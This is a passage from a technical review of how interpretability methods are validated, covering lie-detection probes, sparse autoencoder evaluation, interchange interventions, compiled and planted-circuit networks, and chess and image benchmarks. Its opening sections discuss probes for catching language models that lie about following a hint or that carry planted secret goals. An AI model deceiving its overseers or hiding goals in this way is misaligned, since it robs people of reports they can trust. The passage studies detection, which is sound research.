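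The new probe's perfect score on likelihood and compliance is unsurprising because its training data broke both of those links. Its score of 0.976 in the same-prompt test is more impressive because the probe had never seen the characters. Other confounds probably remain. In a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe did almost perfectly on all three confound tests but scored 0.171 when both answers followed the same prompt. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* doesn't identify the cue responsible.

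### Varied training and the model's own answers

The new probe's success suggests that some failures come from narrow training data and could be fixed. Ying and colleagues found the same when they trained one probe on all their domains together, including sycophancy and the inverted setting. It did about as well on each domain as a probe trained on that domain alone, so a shared direction for truth exists, even though training on single domains had not revealed it. The researchers warned that new kinds of deception might still evade this probe, because it had been trained on examples of every kind in the test.

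Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues tried varied data on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026), assembling 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half the transcripts contain a falsehood, and the dataset is controlled for length and number of messages. Nearly all the falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without knowing what any particular model believed.

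They then tested the probes on lies that do depend on the model's beliefs. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times in a neutral setting, kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time, and treated that answer as the model's belief. Next, they added a hint pointing to another answer and repeated the question until they had one response that kept the original answer and one that switched. Finally, they asked, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", to which "yes" is a lie only if the model had switched its answer.

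The researchers filled in "yes" and "no" in turn and used the difference between the probe's two scores. With the model's reasoning removed, their most flexible probe had a near-perfect AUROC in all but the smallest Qwen3.5 model. This partly addresses Smith and colleagues' complaint about missing labels, because the labels come from the model's own neutral answers.

Simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no" often worked as well as the probe. For most of the larger models, this comparison separated the two cases almost perfectly. In models with planted secret goals, the median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the model's own probabilities. So the probe did find relevant information, but in many cases asking the model would have revealed it too.

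Another problem with the design is that, in each pair, the response that contradicts the model's belief appears to be the one that follows the hint. A probe that detected only whether the model followed the hint would score just as well. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on very different material, which makes this less likely, but their follow-up question is directly about the answer key. Hints that agree with the model's original answer would separate the two explanations, because the model could follow them without contradicting its belief.

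These results don't show that models rely on the directions the probes find. Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model and measured how much more it favoured correct answers. Domain-specific directions helped slightly, while the general direction made the model slightly worse. In the secret-bit game, adding the direction from which the truth could be read perfectly changed at most 2 of 1,000 lies into true answers in Gemma-2-9B, although a stronger intervention had a larger effect in another model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also reports that being able to detect deception does not mean being able to control it.

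### A test that separates truth from its cues

Testing whether a probe reads truth itself requires data in which truth varies independently of every cue researchers can name. Four cues, such as instructions, likelihood, a character's belief and a hint, give 16 combinations, and each should contain equal numbers of true and false statements. The labels should come from the model's own consistent answers in neutral settings. Researchers should then freeze the trained probe, test it on a kind of lie absent from the training data, and compare it with both a classifier given only the text and the model's own answer when asked. A probe that reads truth should do well in all 16 combinations, while one that follows a cue would fail in predictable ones.

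The same procedure could show whether probes fail because the property they target is abstract. Researchers could train a second probe on a property near the input, such as whether a sentence contains a particular word, using training data in which that property correlates with a cue. If both probes fail when the correlation reverses and both recover when retrained on data without it, the training examples caused the failure, as the third view predicts. If only the truth probe keeps failing on new kinds of cases, the sceptics have the better explanation. If a frozen truth probe keeps succeeding on new kinds of lies, that would support the view that probes carry over to abstract features.

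Success would not show whether the model uses the direction. To test that, researchers could take two prompts that differ only in whether a statement is true, and replace the activation's value along the probe's direction in one with the value from the other. If the model relies on the direction, its later answers about the statement should change to match. Changes of the same size along random directions or the directions of known surface cues should not have that effect.

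## Do good scores for sparse autoencoder features show learned abstractions?

Researchers need labeled examples to train a probe, but they can train a sparse autoencoder on any layer's activations without knowing what the layer represents, which makes sparse autoencoders attractive for middle layers. However, they then have tens of thousands of latents and no labels to check them against, so they usually judge the autoencoder by automated scores. High scores are weaker evidence of learned abstractions if something else could also produce them.

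### How a latent gets its score

To score a latent, a language model first reads the texts on which the latent fired most strongly and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires in other texts. The latent's automated interpretability score measures how well these predictions match where it fires.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) mainly used a prediction task called fuzzing. The researchers marked some of the tokens in each text, choosing tokens that activated the latent in some texts and tokens that didn't in others. The judge, a language model, read a description of the latent and identified the texts with the correct tokens marked. The judge's score is an AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. In a related task, detection, the judge only said whether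 a text contained any token that activated the latent.

These tasks favour latents that fire on a single word. If a latent fires only on the word "tasks", the describer can easily spot this, and the judge only has to check whether the markers surround that word. For a latent that responds to irony, the describer has to recognise irony from a few passages, and the judge has to decide which tokens in a new passage are ironic. The first latent will probably score higher even if both are equally real features of the model. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) make the related criticism that the usual procedure confuses the quality of the description with the interpretability of the latent.

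Dictionaries with different kinds of latents can therefore have the same average score. If 90% of a dictionary's latents fire on single words and score 0.90, and the rest are unclear and score 0.60, the average is 0.87. The average is also 0.87 if half the latents fire on single words and score 0.90, and the other half are abstract and score 0.84.

### Similar scores from random weights

Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on what a model has learned, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done for saliency maps. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on the normal models and on three kinds of random network:

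- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so "dog" had a different vector each time it appeared. They expected descriptions of these latents to predict nothing.

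Llama 3.1 70B described and judged 100 latents from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the results for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. Reconstruction measures for the trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to those for the control.

Two latents from the random networks show how this can happen. One, from layer 28 of a network with trained embeddings and otherwise random weights, fired on the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". The other, from layer 20 of a network with only random weights, fired on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark". Both come from deep layers, but they respond to features that can be defined from the tokens.

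### Measures that separated trained from random networks

The researchers had expected the trained models to have more complex latents, so they also measured how widely each latent's activity spread over different tokens. Let p_t be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its most activating texts. The spread is the entropy

H = −Σ_t p_t log₂ p_t.

A latent that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

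Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It tended to be lower in the random networks, whose latents did not become more complex in later layers. The difference also appeared in individual latents from the 6.9-billion-parameter model. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its description usually predicted its activity. The trained model had some latents that responded to many tokens and still scored well, as a latent for an abstract feature should.

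High entropy alone doesn't show that a latent has learned an abstraction, because the control's latents had high entropy at every layer and were meaningless. A latent that fires on whatever word follows "the" would also have high entropy, although its rule is simple. Heap and colleagues therefore say that entropy isn't a direct measure of abstractness. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar increase with depth in a model of medical records. In the model's first layer, 45.7% of latents responded to a single type of token. By layer 6, the average latent responded to 29.9 types, and most latents still drew more than half their activity from one broad category, such as medication or laboratory tests.

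Trained networks also differ from random ones in how often a latent reappears when researchers train the autoencoder again. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2, an early language model, changing only the autoencoders' random starting weights. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run's autoencoder had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. When the researchers repeated this on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of latents that reappeared consistently fell sharply, although latents from the random network could still get high detection scores.

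Stability doesn't measure abstractness either, and it may have collapsed simply because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens while each dictionary had only 16,384 latents. If the latents in the random network mostly stood for single tokens, each run could have represented a different selection of tokens.

### Why random networks give readable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the structure comes from the text. Any given passage uses only a few of the words and topics in the language, so a model's inputs may already be sums of a few features out of many. Write such an input as

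x = Dz + ε,

where z is a list of feature strengths that are mostly near zero, the columns of D are the features' directions, and ε is a little noise. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε.

A random layer changes the features' directions, but the same few features remain strong. A sparse autoencoder can find them again in the layer's output, even though the layer has learned nothing.

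The second explanation is that random networks create sparse structure themselves. The researchers passed both data with sparse features and unstructured Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread through a small random network. Autoencoders could represent the structured inputs much more sparsely than the noise, but the difference was much smaller for the network's outputs, which suggests that the outputs are fairly sparse whatever the input. The researchers found some support for both explanations and left open which matters more in language models.

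Bricken and colleagues had found that automated scores clearly distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one, which seems to conflict with the results of Heap and colleagues. Heap and colleagues saw a similar difference in their smaller models, where random networks scored relatively badly, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. They suspect that larger dictionaries have more specific latents, which are easier for a judge to classify.

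The other result comes from chess, where Karvonen and colleagues had found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a transformer trained on chess games than from a random one. Heap and colleagues reply that text differs from chess data. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has a meaning of its own, so a method that finds rare patterns in text will often find meaningful ones. In chess, a useful concept such as a knight fork need not be rare in this way. If they are right, random networks score well on text because it contains many features that are easy to name from single tokens. This is close to the sceptics' worry that a method can look successful by copying structure from its input.

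### Recovering features that researchers had planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether autoencoders recover the correct features when someone knows what they are. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial activation as

x = Σᵢ bᵢ cᵢ fᵢ,

where fᵢ is the direction of feature i, bᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and cᵢ is its strength. About 20 features were present at a time. The researchers gave the autoencoders every advantage in the settings, with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones.

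The four sparse autoencoder designs compared differ mainly in how they limit the number of active latents. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three designs recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet the three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are many ways to combine 20 of them into a fair approximation of almost any point, so a dictionary can reconstruct the data without containing the features that produced it.

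In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

These percentages make the autoencoders' reconstruction seem worse than it is. The features' probabilities ranged from about 3 in a million to 6 in a hundred, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 9% of features would therefore account for about 59% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder that learns only the common features achieves most of what its training rewards. It will still be poor at finding rare features, and a feature that matters for safety could well be rare. Differences in frequency also can't explain why the three designs missed features when all features were equally common.

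Korznikov and colleagues made their features independent of one another. Real features are not independent, so they repeated the comparison on *SynthSAEBench*, an artificial test with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the features best. *SynthSAEBench* also identifies a design that improves reconstruction by exploiting interference between features without learning the features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* shows that reconstruction could appear to have converged when dictionaries from different runs were hardly more alike than random ones.

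### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions they had prevented from learning fully, using real activations, whose true features are unknown. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had fixed random encoder directions, so training could only affect when a latent fired by adjusting its threshold. A third, the soft-frozen version, could change its decoder directions but had to keep each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

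The main test used layer 12 of the 26 layers in Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents. Besides reconstruction and automated interpretability, the researchers measured two things:

- Sparse probing: they chose the one latent that best separated texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measured how accurately a probe could predict the property from that latent. Chance is 0.5.
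- Causal editing: they replaced some latent values for one word with those for another, for example giving "Paris" some of the values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages success at changing the one fact and at preserving the others.

Their summary compares the fully trained autoencoder with the random baselines and finds small gaps: 0.90 against 0.87 for interpretability, 0.72 against 0.69 for sparse probing, and 0.72 against 0.73 for causal editing. The probing and editing figures each come from whichever baseline did best on that measure. The detailed results for BatchTopK are less even:

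| Version | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No single baseline matched full training in every comparison. Across three layers in two models, the fully trained versions were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Each version had only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that two versions are equal.

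Some of the measures could hardly have shown a difference between frozen and trained dictionaries. In a middle layer of Llama-3-8B, one frozen dictionary explained none of the variance and did no better than chance at probing, but scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained version. A dictionary that changes nothing gets credit for preserving the other facts, so scores around 0.5 in that layer reveal little about either version. Chanin audited a standard set of these benchmarks in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advised against using two of the measures. The others were also noisier and worse at distinguishing between dictionaries than researchers had assumed.

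The baselines were also only partly random. Automated interpretability depends mostly on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the two versions with constrained decoders could train their encoders freely. The version with a random encoder is therefore the better test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. The soft-frozen decoder could also move partway toward true features. If r is a latent's random starting direction and f is a true feature at right angles to it, the direction 0.8r + 0.6f keeps the required cosine similarity of 0.8 with r but also has a similarity of 0.6 with f. But this freedom seems to explain only a little of the result. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity with f to about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

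Every version read activations from a trained language model, and even a random direction in such a layer can pick up something the model has learned. The frozen baselines therefore test whether a high score shows that the autoencoder found the right directions, while Heap and colleagues' random networks test whether it shows that the model learned anything. A high score alone doesn't show either, and because the baselines used middle layers, this weakens much of the evidence for sparse autoencoders in those layers.

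### Latents for a single token

If scores are a poor guide, researchers can remove latents and measure the effect on the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues did this in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) for latents that fire on one word and its close variants. These latents are the easiest to check, because it is easy to see which token each stands for and to find its match in another dictionary. They also tend to be near the input, in line with Liu and Deng's token tests. In GPT-2 Small, 91% were in the first layer.

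For the removal experiments, the researchers chose latents whose decoder direction pointed clearly towards one token's embedding. They removed each latent wherever it was active, measured the change in the model's score for that token, and compared this with the effect of removing other latents of similar strength from the same dictionary. Across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing the chosen latents lowered the token's score significantly more than removing the others in 178 of 208 layer conditions. A separate control suggests that selecting directions resembling the token doesn't fully explain this effect, which remained in eight of the nine layers where the researchers compared the latents with others that were equally well aligned.

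These effects are modest for something described as "necessary". Removing latents that stood for ordinary nouns lowered the token's score by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds against an unaffected token by about 6%. For numbers, the average drop was 0.522, which reduces the odds by about 41%. Removing latents in late layers had larger effects on the output, while removing early latents disrupted more of the layers that followed.

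More surprisingly, the results varied between families of autoencoders. Cho and colleagues recorded whether removing latents from a layer significantly affected any later layer. They also calculated a recovery rate, the share of latents whose token, as read from the same layer's activations after the removal, stayed within about twice its previous rank. A high rate suggests that other latents carry the same information, though the removed latents may instead have contributed little.

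| Model | Autoencoder family | Layers where removal lowered the token's score | Layers where removal affected a later layer | Recovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 | 68.4% |
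| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 95.5% |

The gap between LlamaScope and the other families could come from the models, since LlamaScope's autoencoders are for the last two models and the others are for Gemma models. Comparisons within one model are safer, and they show smaller differences. Across 627 pairs of latents matched by token in the two smaller Gemma models, removing the BatchTopK latent affected later layers more than removing the GemmaScope one. The effect size was 0.36, where 0 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. It was only 0.12 for the effect on the token's final rank. In Gemma-3-1B, effects were significant in 9 layers with GemmaScope and 18 with BatchTopK.

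Cho and colleagues infer that more complex latents "plausibly inherit at least this much instability", because even matching them across two dictionaries is harder. They call this a scope argument and say they haven't demonstrated it. Like the inference from curves to abstract features, it uses the easiest case to predict harder ones. It would hold if instability never decreased as features became more abstract.

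Gerasimov and colleagues' results give a reason to doubt that. The unstable latents, those that failed to reappear in their experiment, were mostly tied to the surface of the text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable latents and 32.0% for stable ones. Stable latents also mattered more for reconstruction and for predicting the next token, and in GPT-2 they became more common with depth. A model may represent a word's identity in several overlapping ways, which would let each dictionary divide it up differently. The same need not be true of a broader meaning.

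Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a direction reappears under one training recipe, while Cho and colleagues compared the effects of removing latents from dictionaries trained in different ways. An abstract latent could reappear in every run of one recipe, and removing it could still have a different effect under another. Cho and colleagues' results show that a causal finding from one dictionary needs checking in a second, but they don't establish a minimum level of instability for abstract latents.

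### Attempts to measure abstraction directly

Several groups have tried to replace general scores with tests of abstraction. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, measured how much of the preceding text a latent depends on. Let z be the latent's activation at the last token and x_t the embedding of the token at position t. The influence of position t is

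J(t) = ‖∂z/∂x_t‖²,

which measures how much z would change if the embedding changed slightly. The researchers divided each J(t) by the total, so that the shares add up to 1, and took the entropy of the shares. A latent for the name "Robert" depended almost entirely on one token and had an entropy near zero. One for expressions of uncertainty drew on many and averaged 5 bits, out of a possible 7 for a window of 128 tokens. In several models, the average rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off.

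The measure was checked against two tests on latents that were unusually active in reasoning text. The first inserted the words most associated with a latent into unrelated passages, to see whether the words alone made it fire or it needed the right context. Given one latent of each kind, the measure ranked the context-dependent one higher 73–84% of the time, depending on the layer. The second tested whether a latent stayed active when the text was reworded, and its results had a correlation of only 0.27 with the measure.

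A latent can depend on a wide context without being abstract. For example, a latent that tracks whether a bracket is still open may depend on a token far back, but its rule is simple. The increase with depth also tracked the same measure taken on the layer's whole activation vector, so part of it may come from attention mixing tokens. A random network also mixes tokens, so running the measure on one would show how much of the increase comes from learning.

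Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Token Scale* that training a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct the activations of one token at a time favours features that record spelling and formatting. Their chunk-level autoencoders instead use the average activation over 32 to 512 tokens. The Mean-Chunk version reconstructs that average, and the Cross-Chunk version predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document.

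The researchers sampled 1,000 latents from each dictionary, trained on layer 21 of the language model Qwen3.5-9B. A latent counted as high-level if at least six of ten texts that strongly activated it shared a concept, and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain the match. For Mean-Chunk, 34.8% of latents passed, compared with 17.2% for BatchTopK on single tokens. The researchers also tested whether latents detect backtracking, when a model gives up one line of reasoning and tries another. A latent could seem to detect this just by firing on the word "wait". With such cue words removed, Mean-Chunk still found 66% of the cases, while the two token-level autoencoders found less than 5%.

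The backtracking result is better evidence for abstraction because it removes the most obvious shortcut, although a detector's success also depends on its false alarm rate. The higher share of high-level latents is more ambiguous, because averaging the vectors of all the words in a passage is often enough to show that it is about medicine, even if no layer has processed them. Chunk-level latents from a random network might therefore pass the same test, and comparing them with the trained network's latents would show how much of the gain comes from averaging alone.

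Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, tested whether general latents relate properly to specific ones in autoencoders trained on images. If one latent stands for tennis and another for tennis rackets, the tennis latent should fire whenever the racket latent does. For a general latent p and a specific latent c, they measured

P(p is active | c is active),

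which should be close to 1. They also expected the general latent to respond to more varied images, and its strength to rise along with that of the specific ones.

They found that the dictionaries generally contained the latents needed for a sensible hierarchy, but that absorption systematically damaged it. In absorption, a specific latent fires instead of the general one in cases the general one should also cover. For example, a tennis latent fires for a court or a serve but not for a racket, which has its own latent, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one active latent than for two. In a milder form, the general latent still fires, but more weakly as the specific one fires more strongly.

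Absorption would be a particular problem for abstract features. A latent described as "false statements" could activate on most kinds of falsehood but not on false medical claims, because another latent activates on those instead. The texts that activate it most would all fit the description and its score could be high, but anyone using it as a detector would miss the false medical claims.

Grandien and colleagues treat a latent as more abstract if the images that activate it are less alike, but a latent that responds to two unrelated things, such as cats and car fronts, would also count as more abstract. They compare only latents that pass a test of interpretability, so their result depends on that test being reliable.

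### How defenders reply

Heap and colleagues criticize the scores, as do Korznikov and colleagues, but neither group concludes that sparse autoencoders fail. Defenders of sparse autoencoders can add that many of the descriptions from random networks were accurate. A random network carries the identity of its tokens, so "fires on 'tasks'" can be a correct description of one of its latents. This differs from guided backpropagation, whose maps people read as explanations of a decision that the maps didn't reflect. The mistake is treating an accurate description as a sign of a learned abstraction.

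They can also point to evidence that doesn't depend on average scores, such as Gorton's missing curve detectors or the swap of Texas for California. A network with random weights couldn't pass the swap test, because it has no sensible answer to change. Both examples are good evidence that the latents aren't meaningless. They are weaker evidence about the typical latent in a middle layer, because the curve detectors were near the input and the Texas example was a selected success with a known answer.

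### Comparing the gain from training

A better experiment would measure how much training adds to the scores of abstract and input-near features in the same model. Researchers could choose an abstract property that they control, such as a bit the model must infer from the prompt, and an input-near one, such as whether a given word appears. They would train full autoencoders from several families, versions with some parts frozen, and autoencoders on a copy of the model with random weights. For each property, they would pick the best latent on one set of wordings and test it on another, because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match any property by chance.

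The quantity to compare is

gain = accuracy of the fully trained latent − accuracy of the best baseline.

The two properties should be about equally hard for a probe trained with labels, because otherwise the easier one may leave no room for a gain. If the gain is similar for both, the methods carry over better than the sceptics expect. A gain for the word but not for the inferred bit would support the sceptics. If neither shows a gain, the scores are not a good reason to trust autoencoders, even near the input.

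The researchers should then take a dictionary from each family, swap the chosen latent's value between two prompts, and check whether the model's answer changes to match. If the swap changes the answer with only some of the dictionaries, the instability that Cho and colleagues found for single tokens extends to at least one abstract feature.

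## Can known answers be built into the middle of a network?

When nobody knows what a middle layer represents, researchers can try to build in an answer they already know. They can write a network's algorithm by hand, train a network on data with a hidden state they can compute, or give a language model a secret and see whether someone else finds it. Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 planted features were a simple version of this, but they were artificial vectors that didn't come from a network.

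A planted feature is a useful test only if the network represents it in roughly the way networks represent features they learn by themselves. Otherwise, researchers still don't know whether a method that finds planted features also finds learned ones, which is the same transfer problem they have with methods checked on features near the input.

### Swapping an intermediate value

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, use the interchange intervention to test whether a network follows a given algorithm. They run the network on two inputs, copy an intermediate value from the second run into the first, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

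Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at a location L. The input (1, 2, 3) gives 6, and the input (4, 6, 8) gives 18. If researchers copy the activations at L from the second run into the first, the hypothesis predicts

(4 + 6) + 3 = 13.

Other outputs would point to other explanations. The answer would stay at 6 if the network didn't use L. It would be 9 if L held only a, 10 if L held only b, and 18 if L already held the full sum.

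If the network gives the predicted answer for every pair of inputs, L does the same job in the network as a + b does in the algorithm. There are usually too many pairs to try, so researchers test a sample and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. A probe could read a + b from a place that the rest of the network ignores, but a swap there would leave the answer at 6.

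Geiger and colleagues used swaps on two models that judged the logical relation between sentences. They knew one algorithm that solves the task because it had produced the labels. A model based on BERT got 88% of a hard test set right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the algorithm. An older type of network got 46% right and showed no sign of the algorithm.

### Compiling a program into weights

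In *Tracr*, Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) go further by choosing the algorithm before building the network. Their compiler turns short programs into transformer weights. Operations on individual tokens become MLP layers, and operations that move information between tokens become attention layers. Each variable has its own directions throughout the network, at right angles to those of every other variable.

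One program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x. An MLP layer marks each token as x or not x, and the next attention layer averages these marks. The activations have 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the inputs, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. A researcher testing an interpretability method on this network knows exactly what the method should find.

Compiled networks are very unlike trained ones, though. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, which makes them easier to read. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to turn compiled weights back into programs. It recovered more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. They attribute this to the simple form of the weights, so the result is weak evidence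 about trained weights.

Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compressed the activations into fewer dimensions, while all the other weights stayed fixed. The program for the letter x worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The result was less reassuring for a sorting program, which counts how many tokens are smaller than each token to find its place in the sorted list, then moves it there. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. It seemed to store each token's place as a single number, instead of using a separate dimension for each possible place as the compiled network did.

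The training changed the encoding even though it explicitly penalised departures from the original layer outputs. The training was light, but afterwards the researchers could no longer treat the program's annotations as an exact answer. They recommend using compiled models as a "minimum bar" for a method, since passing on them doesn't fully validate it.

### Training a program in

Another approach is to assign parts of a network to variables in the program, then train the network so that swapping a part has the same effect as swapping its variable. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) introduced this method.

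Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, found that a network can pass every such swap even when parts not assigned to any variable still affect the output. Their stricter version of the procedure also swaps the unassigned parts and penalises any change in the output. They used it to train 86 small transformers. 85 follow compiled programs, and the last follows a simplified circuit for a task in which a sentence mentions Mary and John, then has John give something away, and the model should name Mary as the recipient.

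The researchers then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks and scored how well each identified the planted circuit's connections. Two of the methods were ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, and subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. Earlier comparisons, which relied partly on circuits people had worked out by hand, hadn't clearly shown which of the two was better. ACDC did better on the planted circuits (p ≈ 0.0004), and the effect size means that its score would beat subnetwork probing's about 74% of the time.

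The planting may have influenced this ranking. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers had trained them until they passed every swap in the validation data. Small gradients would put methods that use them at a disadvantage, although one such method did about as well as ACDC. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on these networks won't give faithful results in large models either. But a method that relies on gradients could fail on these networks and still work on one with normal gradients.

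In other respects the networks are more realistic than compiled ones. In the example the researchers show, the weights are distributed much as in a normally trained network. Setting unassigned parts to zero did change the output, so parts outside the planted circuit may also contribute, although the researchers consider that kind of ablation unreliable. Each network also performs only one task and has so few features that the researchers didn't test sparse autoencoders on them. Finding the planted circuit shows that a method can locate a computation when people chose both the algorithm and where to put it, but a network trained without a planted circuit might have solved the task with different intermediate steps.

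### A hidden board

In board games, researchers can know the answer without building it into the model. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, studied small language models trained on written lists of chess or Othello moves. The chess model was trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. Its training data included neither a board nor the rules, but researchers can replay the moves to work out where every piece stands.

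The researchers trained over 500 sparse autoencoders for each game on activations after the sixth of eight layers. For chess, they listed 768 properties of the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. They then measured how well latents matched these properties using

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P, the precision, is how often the property holds when the latent fires, and R, the recall, is how often the latent fires when the property holds. Coverage is the F1 of the best latent for each property, averaged over all properties. For the reconstruction score, the researchers selected latents with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games and used them to rebuild the boards in 1,000 others.

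| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autoencoder on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Latents that fire only in particular situations could explain why reconstruction is so much higher than coverage. Suppose four latents each fire in a different quarter of the positions with a knight on f3, and never otherwise. Each has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4, but together they identify the knight every time. A researcher who treated any one of them as the model's "knight on f3" feature would miss three quarters of the cases.

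The random network did very badly, although random networks can get good automated interpretability scores on text. The board measures also showed that dictionaries of 8,192 latents were better than those of 4,096, a difference the usual measures had not shown. The probes show that the autoencoders failed to recover some of the information in the layer.

This design largely avoids the worry about artificial answers, because the model developed its representation of the board in ordinary training. That representation even differed from the researchers' list. Latents tended to track "my king" rather than "the white king", so the researchers used only activations from just before White's move, when the two are the same.

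A high score shows that a latent matches the board position, but not that the model uses the latent to choose its move. The researchers also chose the list of properties, and their list could leave out strategic ideas the model relies on. Finally, a short program can work out where the knight is from the moves, even though no single token gives its location, but no such program exists for deciding whether a speaker is lying.

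### Pictures that differ in one attribute

Images allow a similar approach with models people actually use. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) starts from photographs of birds that people had labeled with attributes such as a striped belly. The researchers used an image generator to change one attribute while keeping the bird, its pose and the background the same, then removed failed edits by hand. A second set of pairs shows everyday scenes with and without one kind of object.

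The researchers first used ordinary photographs to find up to three latents that together matched each attribute. They then checked whether these latents switched on or off when the attribute changed:

score = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the average change in the latents for the attribute that the edit added, and Δ_rem is the average change in the latents for the attribute it removed. Each set of latents counts as 1 if any of them is active and 0 otherwise. If an edit turns a plain belly into a striped one, the latents for stripes should go from 0 to 1 and the latents for a plain belly from 1 to 0, so the pair would score 1 − (−1) = 2.

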